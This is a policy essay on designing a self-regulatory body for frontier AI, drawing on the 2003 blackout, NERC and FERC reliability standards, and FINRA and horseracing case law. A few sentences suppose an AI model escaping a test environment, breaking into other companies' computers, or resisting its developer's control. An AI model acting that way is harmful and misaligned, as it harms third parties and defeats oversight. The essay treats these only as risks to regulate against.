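The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives a timeline of the day, in places to the second. The failure began in the part of Ohio around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The weather was hot but not unusual, and FirstEnergy had handled higher demand before. Just before 3:05 p.m. the system could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, but the control rooms were in worse condition than the lines.

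Early that afternoon a generating unit near Cleveland had shut down. At 2:14 FirstEnergy's computers began to fail, including the software that should have raised an alarm when a line went out. The company had no backup tools and no procedure to make sure its operators knew whether their monitoring tools were working, and its computer staff and operators did not communicate effectively. The operators therefore did not realize that their alarms had stopped working.

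At 3:05 one of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into a tree and shut down. Within an hour two more had done the same. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after the first failure to secure the system, but it did not do so because its operators did not understand what was happening.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) should also have noticed the problem. As the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area and 36 others, it was responsible for watching the wider grid and warning companies of danger. But its computer model lacked live data for an important Ohio line, and MISO was using out-of-date readings to watch for overloads. It therefore did not detect that one more failure could overload FirstEnergy's system. PJM, the neighboring coordinator, and the utility American Electric Power tried to relieve the lines by canceling power trades, without realizing that this would not solve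 the problem. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for handling a danger that one saw in the other's area.

FirstEnergy could have cut power to some of its own customers, as the operator in Boise had done in 1996. But it had no adequate automatic system for doing so around Cleveland and Akron, and its operators did not order the cuts manually. Cutting power is a hard decision for a utility because its own customers lose power immediately, while many of the people it protects live elsewhere.

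Starting at 3:39, the lower-voltage lines in northern Ohio, which had taken on the extra load, failed one after another. Shortly before 4:06, after trouble had been building in Ohio for an hour, another 345-kilovolt line shut down, and the cascade spread through northern Ohio and into Michigan. At 4:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern interconnection, and by 4:12 it had split into electrical islands, many of which went dark.

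About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Seven violations and no penalty

NERC found seven violations of its policies. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It failed to return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes, did not warn its neighbors, did not use its tools for predicting the effect of the next failure, and gave its operators inadequate monitoring equipment. MISO committed two, by failing to alert other coordinators and by relying on old data. The seventh was MISO and PJM's lack of joint procedures. NERC could not penalize any of these violations, or even require companies to correct problems it found in audits.

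None of the seven violations concerned trees, even though trees had shut down the first three 345-kilovolt lines to fail. NERC had no specific requirements for controlling vegetation, although trees had contributed to a blackout in the West seven years earlier. Other rules were too vague. The investigators could not identify which requirement MISO and PJM had broken, because NERC's policy did not specify what their joint procedures should contain. Some planning rules were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could interpret them as allowing its inadequate practices. The power to impose fines would not have fixed missing or vague rules.

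The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed the rules' vagueness partly on how NERC made them. NERC had no structural independence from the industry, and its members voted on the standards, so the companies were at least as responsible as NERC for unclear or lax rules. The industry knew about some of the gaps but was slow to close them. Audits also went only as far as companies would support.

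The task force concluded that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". The caution is justified, because the prospect of an audit and a fine gives a company a reason to trim its trees and test its alarms but can't guarantee that the alarms will work on a given day.

The task force concluded that restructuring did not cause the 2003 blackout, according to the Department of Energy's *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006), though some people blamed competition. Overgrown trees and untested software are ordinary neglect, and a monopoly utility could have been just as careless. Competition does help explain why the industry had asked for binding rules in the 1990s.

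### Ninety standards, then a law

The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Only Congress could do that, but NERC could rewrite the rules on its own, and by November 2004 it had turned its old policies into 90 measurable standards, called "Version 0". They took effect on 1 April 2005, though FERC notes that compliance was still voluntary.

The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005, just under two years after the blackout. According to First and Faugust, its reliability section, Section 215, repeats NERC's draft almost word for word. On 20 July 2006, FERC certified NERC, which the law firm Troutman calls the only obvious candidate.

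NERC listed 102 standards in its April 2006 application, but FERC counted 107, of which it approved 83 and asked for more information about 24. NERC probably submitted five more after its application.

FERC approved the 83 standards on 15 March 2007, and they became enforceable on 18 June. When it approved them, FERC also asked NERC to revise 56, according to Troutman. It chose to enforce imperfect rules while NERC improved them, but held back another 24 that it thought incomplete. It took 22 months to get from the law to the first binding standards, even with an existing organization, a full set of rules and decades of experience, which is much more than an AI regulator would start with.

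### What the blackout added

The 2003 blackout clearly helped make reliability rules binding. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, credit it with creating the political momentum to pass the law. But earlier disasters had not been enough. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council, the 1977 blackout to a federal power that nobody used, and the 1996 blackouts to contracts that companies could decline or leave.

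Ontario made NERC's rules mandatory on 1 May 2002, 15 months before the 2003 blackout, which shows that rules can become binding without a disaster. Ontario still lost power in the blackout because the failure began in Ohio, where the same rules were voluntary. Binding rules in one jurisdiction do not protect it from careless companies elsewhere on the same grid. Similarly, an AI system that breaks out of a test environment can do harm outside the state or country that regulates its developer.

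By 2003 the industry had agreed on a draft law and on the kind of body that should enforce it. The blackout made the issue urgent, and the investigation connected particular violations to a disaster the public had lived through. NERC's count of 681 violations in 2000 had no such effect, since few people outside the industry had any reason to notice it. Congress still took two more years to pass the law, as part of a much larger energy bill. It might eventually have passed the law without a blackout, but it had failed to for several years despite the industry's support.

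This suggests that, for AI, it matters how much people agree on before a disaster. The AI bills before Congress in December 2026 still differ on points as basic as who should test models. The electricity industry and the government had spent years settling comparable questions before the blackout. If a serious AI accident happened now, Congress might have to settle the AI questions in a few weeks.

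## The legal power to bind companies

Congress answered these questions for the grid in Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which is about three pages long and appears in the U.S. Code at *Title 16—Conservation § 824o*. The section binds every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system, and none of them can opt out.

### Who has to obey

Congress did not define a "user" of the system, and FERC declined to. First and Faugust explain that FERC feared a definition would be either too broad to be useful or too narrow to cover everyone it should. As a general guide, FERC said that anyone directly connected to the system who buys, sells or transmits power over it is a user, while an ordinary retail customer is not. It rejected a definition from NERC that might have excluded large factories that draw power directly from the high-voltage network.

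Companies would struggle to follow such an open-ended law if they had to work out for themselves whether it covered them. NERC solves most of this problem by keeping a list of registered entities based on numerical thresholds. For many years the thresholds generally covered lines at 100 kilovolts or more and single generating units above 20 megavolt-amperes, a measure of capacity. NERC can also register a smaller company if it is material to the grid's reliability.

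The thresholds for registration can change without a new law. In 2022 FERC found that wind and solar plants too small to have to register were shutting down together after a single fault, which made them dangerous as a group. It ordered NERC to register them but let NERC choose the new threshold. A company that thinks it shouldn't be registered can appeal, first within NERC and then to FERC. Companies have filed only about 35 such appeals since 2007.

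Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a similar combination for AI. The law would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 computing operations, and the supervising agency could also designate companies that had plainly structured themselves to avoid the rules. Thomas would have the agency, rather than the SRO, update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do, because established developers could otherwise set the boundary to their own advantage. Flexibility matters more for AI than for the grid because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

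Section 215 also covers the federal government, which owns dams and power lines, but NERC cannot fine it. NERC tried to impose a $19,500 fine on the Southwestern Power Administration, an Energy Department agency that sells hydroelectric power, for violating several standards. The agency did not dispute the violations or its duty to follow the standards, but argued that it was immune from fines. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in August 2014.

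In *Southwestern Power Administration v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), Judge Srinivasan explained that Congress must waive the government's immunity from fines in unmistakable terms. The provision on who must comply refers to the United States, but the one on penalties does not, and the court had to read any ambiguity in the government's favor. The agencies conceded that FERC could still audit them and order them to comply.

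The sum was trivial, but the same reasoning would apply if a federal laboratory or the military trained a frontier model. An AI SRO could not fine either one unless Congress included the government in the penalty clause.

Congress limited what NERC's standards can cover. A standard may govern how companies run their existing equipment, including its cybersecurity, and how they design planned additions. But neither NERC nor FERC may order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line. NERC can warn in a report that a region has too few power plants, but others decide whether to build more. States may still regulate the safety and adequacy of electric service, as long as they do not contradict a reliability standard.

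An AI law would need a similar boundary. For example, Congress would have to decide whether an SRO could order a developer to build a more secure data center, or only forbid it from running a dangerous model without one.

### Approving a standard and ordering one

Any organization could have applied to become the grid's SRO. Before certifying one, FERC had to find that it could develop and enforce adequate standards. The organization's rules had to make it independent of the companies it would regulate while giving them fair representation. They also had to divide its costs fairly among electricity users, open its rule-writing to public comment and provide fair procedures for penalties, which may include limits on a company's operations as well as fines. The certificate does not expire, but FERC required NERC to submit an assessment of its own performance after three years and requires another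 every five years.

NERC must file each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it after finding it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it judges the content of a standard, but may not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition. This division is sensible because industry engineers may know best how far a tree branch should be from a power line, but they also work for companies that could gain from a rule their rivals can't afford to follow. An agency overseeing an AI self-regulatory organization would also need to judge effects on competition independently, especially if the largest developers wrote the first drafts of the standards.

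Due weight does not mean presuming that NERC is right. When FERC wrote its regulations in 2006, it rejected a suggestion to presume a standard acceptable if NERC had developed it through an accredited process.

FERC cannot correct a standard itself. It can only send the standard back to NERC or order NERC to submit one on "a specific matter". First and Faugust report that FERC has often issued such orders. Section 215 does not mention deadlines, but FERC's regulations let it set one for NERC's submission, provided it leaves time for public participation.

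*When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) examines a question these provisions leave open, which is how far FERC can go in prescribing the way NERC addresses a specific matter. If FERC ordered a standard to prevent contact between trees and lines, NERC would still choose the method, but if the order required a gap of exactly four feet, FERC would effectively be writing the rule itself.

Thomas says that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately. This is too strong, because Section 215 lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action to make NERC obey its orders. FERC can also change NERC's internal rules after public notice. But neither power lets FERC supply a missing standard. If NERC kept submitting weak drafts, FERC could punish it, but the grid would still lack the rule.

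The SEC can supply the missing rule because it may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the SROs it supervises, including FINRA. It had less control in 1934, when Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps.

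Thomas would combine the two models. The supervisor of an AI SRO could ask it for a rule, due by a deadline set in law, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He expects the threat to usually be enough, since developers would rather draft a rule themselves than have officials do it. Without such pressure, he thinks an SRO would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stopping. A politically motivated supervisor could abuse the power to write rules, so Thomas would limit that power to listed subjects and let companies challenge the supervisor's decisions in court.

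### How much control the Constitution requires

The private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to exercise government power only if it remains subordinate to a public agency. Courts have recently considered what counts as subordinate in a series of cases about the regulation of horse racing.

In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress quickly gave the FTC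 power to change the Authority's rules, using wording from securities law. Three appeals courts have since accepted the revised rule-writing arrangement.

The courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's consent. The FTC could review a penalty only after the Authority had imposed it.

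The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports that the decision was unanimous and treated the FTC as having the final say over both rules and enforcement. The judges reasoned that an agency that can rewrite the rules can also use them to restrain the enforcer. The Eighth Circuit had agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court sent all these cases back for reconsideration in 2025.

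The Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm's July analysis, reports that the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Court to hear their case and that the Authority planned to appeal its own loss. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold in the meantime.

The Authority had cited FINRA in its defense. The Fifth Circuit answered that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and withdraw its registration, while the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. These powers are a basis for comparing the existing SROs with Thomas's design.

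| Can the supervisor... | FERC over NERC | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horseracing authority | Thomas's AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject a proposed rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| write or change a rule? | No, but it can order NERC to submit one | Yes | Yes, since Congress amended the law | Yes, if the SRO responds inadequately |
| penalize companies itself? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
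| remove the SRO's directors? | No express power | Yes | No | No, but it can veto new ones |
| withdraw the SRO's status? | Yes, as a last resort | Yes | No | Not specified, but it can sanction the SRO |

NERC's enforcement power looks legally safer than the horseracing authority's, because FERC can bring its own cases and has time to intervene before a NERC penalty takes effect. NERC is more vulnerable on standards, since FERC can't rewrite them. FERC can still reject a standard because it disagrees with the policy, which the FTC originally could not do. But Thomas notes that some courts have suggested a supervisor also needs the power to edit.

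An AI SRO would face the hardest legal questions when it tried to keep a company or a model off the market. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage through an expedited process, which would have put the firm out of the securities business before the SEC reviewed the merits. The D.C. Circuit concluded in a preliminary ruling that this was probably unconstitutional, but it did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure was lawful.

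Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably want a public agency to review that decision first too. The delay is tolerable for a fine for failing to trim trees near a power line, but if a model has broken into other companies' computers, someone may need to shut it down the same day. The simplest solution is to let the supervising agency issue emergency orders based on evidence from the SRO.

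The Cato Institute argues that closer government control makes an SRO more likely to survive in court but also brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) contains the abstract of a paper by Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier argues that the government knows less about AI than the labs do, that its procedures are too slow, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But he considers this case for private expertise incomplete, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate.

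The tension appears manageable for routine work on the grid. FERC has the authority to intervene in NERC penalties but lets most of them become final without a hearing, so it does not have to redo every case. The tension would be worse for AI if most of the SRO's important decisions were about whether a company could release a model, because the agency might have to approve each one in advance.

### Private directors, juries and the president

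The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, thinks no amount of supervision would be enough. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy of it for AI would have the same defect. FINRA's officials enforce federal law, but no one appoints them the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for federal officers. The foundation made this argument about FINRA in a brief it filed in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in the summer of 2026.

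The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the horseracing authority, although it struck down the authority's enforcement powers in the same ruling. It held that the Appointments Clause did not apply because the authority was not a government entity, relying on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision about Amtrak. The lower court had noted that the government neither created the authority nor appointed its directors. Courts would have to depart from this reasoning or distinguish it to adopt Morgan's position.

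NERC is in a good position under that test, since the industry founded it decades before Section 215 and the government does not choose its board. Congress also declared in 2005 that NERC would not be a government agency, but that helps its case less because in *Lebron* the Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes despite a similar declaration.

A new AI body would need a more careful design. Thomas suggests that the law could name its first independent directors, or set up a committee including political representatives to choose them. Doing this only once would be safer than giving officials permanent power to appoint most of the board, a factor that weighed heavily in *Lebron*. The SRO would also be more like NERC if developers founded it before Congress acted, as SAFA's founders plan to do.

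Even if an SRO may impose a fine, the company might have a right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. It reasoned that such penalties are meant to punish and deter, and that the charge closely resembled fraud under the common law, the judge-made law that juries traditionally applied. The Court left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules were technical and had no close common-law equivalent.

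A rule that developers must test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons looks more like the workplace rules, while an accusation that a developer lied to its auditors looks more like fraud. An AI law could reduce the risk by sending accusations of deception to court and letting the SRO handle technical breaches. Orders to run more tests or monitor a model more closely would also raise less of a jury problem than fines, because they do not make a developer pay for past conduct.

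The right to a jury limits the government, so courts would also have to decide whether it applies to a private enforcer. Some horse trainers have raised this question in challenges to their punishments. The racing authority treats participation in a race as consent to its procedures, but whether that consent is knowing and voluntary is unresolved. Section 215 lets FERC review a NERC penalty on the written record, without a jury, so a broad ruling for the trainers could also affect penalties in the grid system.

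The supervising agency has also become easier for a president to control. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. Executive power includes writing binding rules, judging cases inside an agency and suing companies on the government's behalf.

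The decision concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists FERC among dozens of agencies whose similar protections now look vulnerable. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor also listed the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, an exception that a new AI agency could hardly claim.

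Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from the SRO. The president cannot dismiss a private board, and under Thomas's design only the board could remove its own members. This might protect technical judgments from a change of administration. But the supervisor would then lack the power to remove directors, and the SEC's power to do so helped persuade the Fifth Circuit that FINRA is under public control. Someone who shares Morgan's view could also cite *Slaughter* against the plan, arguing that if enforcing federal law is executive power, moving it to people the president cannot dismiss looks like a way around the ruling. Thomas would reply that the supervisor approves the rules, hears appeals and can enforce the rules itself, so the private board never has final authority. His design is defensible, but its strength depends on how courts resolve the horseracing cases.

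### Binding developers without a new law

A voluntary body mostly avoids these constitutional problems because it does not exercise government power over anyone who objects, but it needs another way to keep companies from leaving.

Developers could bind themselves by contract, as the western utilities did in the 1990s. SAFA's members could agree to outside tests, fines and a long notice period for withdrawal. Each could also deposit a large sum that it would lose if it left early, though American courts may refuse to enforce this if the sum looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. Once a company had left and paid what it owed, none of the rules would apply to it.

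Antitrust law is a greater obstacle to the stronger versions of such a contract. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to share test methods or report incidents in the same format carries fairly little risk. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. It would also be much riskier for members and cloud companies to agree to refuse computing power to a developer that stays out, but this would be one of the few private sanctions strong enough to stop an unwilling company.

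Such an agreement could still violate antitrust law even if the companies meant well. A professional society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would have a better case if they limited their agreement to specific tests and let each company decide when to release its models. The Justice Department could say in advance that it did not intend to sue, as it did for the western utilities, but rivals could still sue for triple damages.

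The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, offers more protection. Thomas proposes that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers under this law, as an early version of an SRO. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. Officials must first find that the agreement serves national defense, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

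A developer could still withdraw. It would lose protection for any later cooperation with its rivals, but a company that no longer wanted to cooperate would not need that protection. The Act would therefore make cooperation safer for willing companies but do little to stop others from leaving.

The government could also put pressure on developers as a customer. Under Thomas's plan, the SRO would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed the approved version. A company that left the SRO would lose government business but could keep selling to everyone else. Losing that business would matter most to developers with large defense contracts, and least to those that give their models away or sell mainly to consumers.

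Procurement rules have one strong sanction, which is that a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim about its compliance to get paid can owe the government triple damages under the False Claims Act. How much these rules can require of contractors is less certain. Several appeals courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors because they doubted that his general authority over purchasing extended that far. A requirement to test the model that an agency is buying would be easier to defend than one covering every model its developer trains, including those it uses only internally. The government can choose what it buys without violating antitrust law, but developers could face antitrust claims if they wrote the standard together to shut out a competitor.

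Stock exchange rules would reach companies through their investors. A developer that disliked an audit rule could usually take its shares off the exchange within a few weeks of announcing it would do so. Even if the SEC applied the rule to every exchange, the company could go private.

The SEC might not have the authority to impose such a rule on every exchange. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck down a shareholder voting rule that the SEC had tried to apply to all exchanges. In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit threw out board diversity rules that the SEC had approved for Nasdaq, because it saw too little connection between them and the purposes of securities law. AI audits are more closely connected to those purposes if investors need them to judge the risk of lawsuits or an expensive accident. The connection is weaker where the danger falls mainly on people other than investors, and preventing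 that danger is the main reason to have an AI safety regulator. SEC supervision can also shield exchange rules from antitrust claims, but courts have based that protection on the need to make securities regulation work and might not extend it to AI safety.

The government has also shown that it can bind a developer without an SRO. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The companies couldn't avoid the restrictions by resigning from an organization, but they also had no published standard to follow beforehand. Export controls may be useful in an emergency, but they can't replace rules that set out in advance what every developer must do.

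Procurement conditions combined with an agreement under the Defense Production Act are probably the strongest arrangement available without an act of Congress. This arrangement could produce tested standards and give several large developers a reason to follow them. A developer determined to stay out still could, which was also the weakness of the western contracts.

### Choosing a supervisor

If Congress passes a law, it will have to choose who supervises the SRO. Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan reportedly named the SEC, which knows more about supervising SROs than any other agency. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for handling secrets that it would need to evaluate models for biological or cyber threats. He prefers to build on CAISI, which already has some of that expertise. He would move CAISI's model testing and coordination between agencies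 out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the non-regulatory standards agency that houses CAISI, and turn them into a supervisor within the Commerce Department.

The main objection to CAISI as supervisor is that it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. Thomas accepts this but thinks it matters less after *Slaughter*, because any supervisor will follow the president's policy wherever Congress puts it. He is right that a commission's members can no longer count on keeping their jobs, but a commission may still offer some protection. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, before a commission acts. A single CAISI director would not need any colleague's agreement. However, a president could prevent a commission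 from acting by leaving seats empty, which would be dangerous if only the commission could stop a model.

A new agency could have both technical staff and several commissioners, but Thomas thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The Cato Institute proposes several small private bodies under existing agencies instead of a single supervisor, for example one for cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a common minimum standard, and only public agencies could block models or impose penalties without prompt outside review. This would bring more expertise to each test, but developers might look for the most lenient body. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a model that resisted its developer's control in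 a way that fit neither category.

FERC's experience makes an agency's lack of technical expertise look like a weaker reason to rule it out. Before 2005 FERC mainly regulated energy markets, and according to First and Faugust it had to set up an Office of Electric Reliability for its new task. The SEC could also hire technical staff, or borrow them from CAISI. But FERC already knew many of the companies and could start from NERC's existing standards, while an AI supervisor would have to judge new standards while still learning the subject. That favors starting with the CAISI staff who already test models, whichever agency has final authority.

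## Writing standards that can be checked

FERC can order NERC to produce a standard, but people from the industry write and vote on it. CIP-014, the standard for protecting substations against physical attack, went through every stage of that process unusually fast. In April 2013, attackers had fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but repairs took almost a month. At the time, no NERC standard required owners to protect substations against gunfire.

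### From request to enforcement

A standard normally starts with a written request, which NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) lets anyone submit. The Standards Committee, which the industry elects, decides whether to accept the request and must explain any refusal in writing. For CIP-014, the committee had little choice, because on 7 March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to file a standard.

The committee then appoints a drafting team of industry experts. NERC supplies lawyers and technical writers, who have no vote. The committee can send a draft back if it is unclear or unenforceable, but cannot tell the team to change the technical content. Each requirement should specify who must do what, under what conditions and to what end. While drafting the rule, the team also works with NERC's enforcement staff on the worksheet that auditors will use, so that both sides can find any disagreements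 about what counts as evidence before the rule becomes binding.

The public has at least 45 days to comment on the first full draft, and the industry votes during the last ten days. If the draft fails, the team can revise it and hold another round of comment and balloting. The second round must last at least 30 days, and later rounds at least 20. NERC sets no limit on the number of ballots. For CIP-014, the committee shortened the usual periods to meet FERC's deadline.

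A draft that passes the vote goes to NERC's board, which can adopt or reject it but not change it. The board adopted CIP-014 on 13 May 2014, and NERC filed it with FERC ten days later. Drafting and voting had taken 77 days from FERC's order. FERC approved the standard that November and allowed companies time to prepare, so it became enforceable on 1 October 2015, 16 months after the filing.

The standard was quick to write partly because it leaves so much to the companies, including whether to install walls or cameras. Owners must work out which of their large substations could destabilize the grid or cause cascading failures if attackers destroyed them, and an unaffiliated expert must check that assessment. The owner then studies the threats to each critical site and writes a security plan, which an outsider also reviews. An owner that rejects the reviewer's advice must record its reasons.

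Even so, FERC made NERC remove the word "widespread" from the draft because nobody had defined it. The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability", so an owner could have used the word to argue that a substation didn't count.

### How the votes count

Companies and individuals vote on each standard in ten industry segments, including transmission owners, generators, power traders, large and small consumers, and government bodies. A ballot is valid only if at least 75 percent of those who signed up to vote on that standard respond. To pass, the standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.

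NERC calculates the weighted vote by averaging the fraction in favor across segments. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without a written comment, so opponents have to tell the drafters what they object to.

Suppose that two segments of ten voters each vote nine to one in favor of a standard, and that a segment of 100 votes 70 to 30 against it, with every opponent commenting:

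| Segment | In favor | Against | Fraction in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| All voters | 48 | 72 | 0.40 |
| Weighted result | | | (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.70 |

Only 40 percent of the voters support the standard, but it passes with 70 percent of the weighted vote. A voter in segment A has ten times as much influence as one in segment C. The formula stops the segment with the most companies from outvoting all the others.

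Weighting can also lower the approval percentage. In one ballot in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 of the 462 votes that count (75 percent) are in favor, but the weighted result is 68.6 percent, which only just passes.

Under NERC's formula, a segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a full segment's weight per voter, so that two or three companies can't control a whole segment's vote. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic formed a segment of frontier developers, it would have only three-tenths of the normal weight. The result would depend mostly on who else could vote, such as cloud providers, businesses that build products on the models, independent testers and the public.

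### Twelve years to a winter standard

The rules for protecting power plants against cold took far longer than CIP-014. In February 2011 a cold spell in Texas and the Southwest froze equipment at many plants, and rolling blackouts affected 3.2 million customers in Texas. FERC and NERC jointly investigated and found that some of the same plants had failed in a 1989 freeze, after which state regulators had recommended better protection but not required it. Their August 2011 report again urged owners to prepare for winter, and NERC followed it with a voluntary guideline.

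Another freeze in January 2018 brought the grid in the south-central states close to blackouts. A second joint report recommended a mandatory standard, and in 2019 NERC opened a project to write one. The standard was still unfinished in February 2021, when 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states broke down, failed to start or had to reduce their output. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths.

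FERC approved the first cold-weather requirements that August, and they took effect on 1 April 2023, 12 years after the first of these failures. They mainly required owners to have a winter plan for each unit, maintain its freeze protection and train staff. A stricter standard, EOP-012, took effect in October 2024. It requires plants to be able to run at a very low temperature that each owner calculates for its site.

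CIP-014 and the winter rules differ in several ways that could explain the gap. FERC set a 90-day deadline after Metcalf but did not order a winter standard after the 2011 freeze. CIP-014 affected a limited number of substations, whose owners could usually recover the cost through regulated prices. Winter protection affected a great many power plants, and those that sold into competitive markets had no assurance of recovering the cost. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. But the number of people harmed didn't determine the speed, since nobody lost power in the Metcalf attack and millions did in the 2011 freeze.

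### When the industry votes no

A ballot can also stop a standard that FERC has ordered. FERC objected to this in 2010, and the following year NERC gained a new power under Section 321 of its Rules of Procedure. If voters reject a standard that a regulator has ordered, the board can call a technical conference, quickly hold another ballot and, as a last resort, have a standard prepared and send it to FERC without the voters' approval.

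The board did not use this power until August 2024, for a standard requiring wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected during brief grid disturbances instead of shutting down together. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* explains that the draft had failed several ballots and that FERC's deadline was 4 November. The drafters revised the standard after a technical conference, and it passed a new ballot. The board adopted it in October.

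The board went further with the winter standard, EOP-012. FERC had approved it in June 2024 but told NERC to clarify parts of it by 27 March 2025. According to NERC, the revised version received only 44.54 percent of the weighted vote, barely more than in the previous ballot. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025) reports that the board invoked Section 321 again and sent the revised standard to FERC without ballot approval. FERC approved it in September 2025.

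These two cases show that industry voting can block a rule even after a disaster and an order from the supervisor, whether or not such voting amounts to capture. The override worked, but it depends on a regulator's order. As planned in September 2026, SAFA would have no government supervisor to give one. Its founders could still let an independent board overrule the members, but the board would have to decide when to do so, and members who disliked the result could leave.

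### Speeding up the process

NERC's board set up a task force on its standards process in February 2025. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, written for the Regional Entity in Texas, attributes the task force's creation to the trouble over these two standards and to older difficulties in keeping up with cybersecurity. According to NERC's *MSPPTF White Paper* (2025), the task force's purpose is to develop standards as fast as new risks emerge.

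The board accepted the final recommendations in February 2026. They change how NERC chooses, drafts and votes on standards, according to Mitchell's *NERC standard modernization effort moves to implementation phase*. One recommendation, described in a later article by Mitchell, is to set priorities for new standards twice a year. Reform is also subject to delay, because NERC needs FERC's approval to change its Rules of Procedure.

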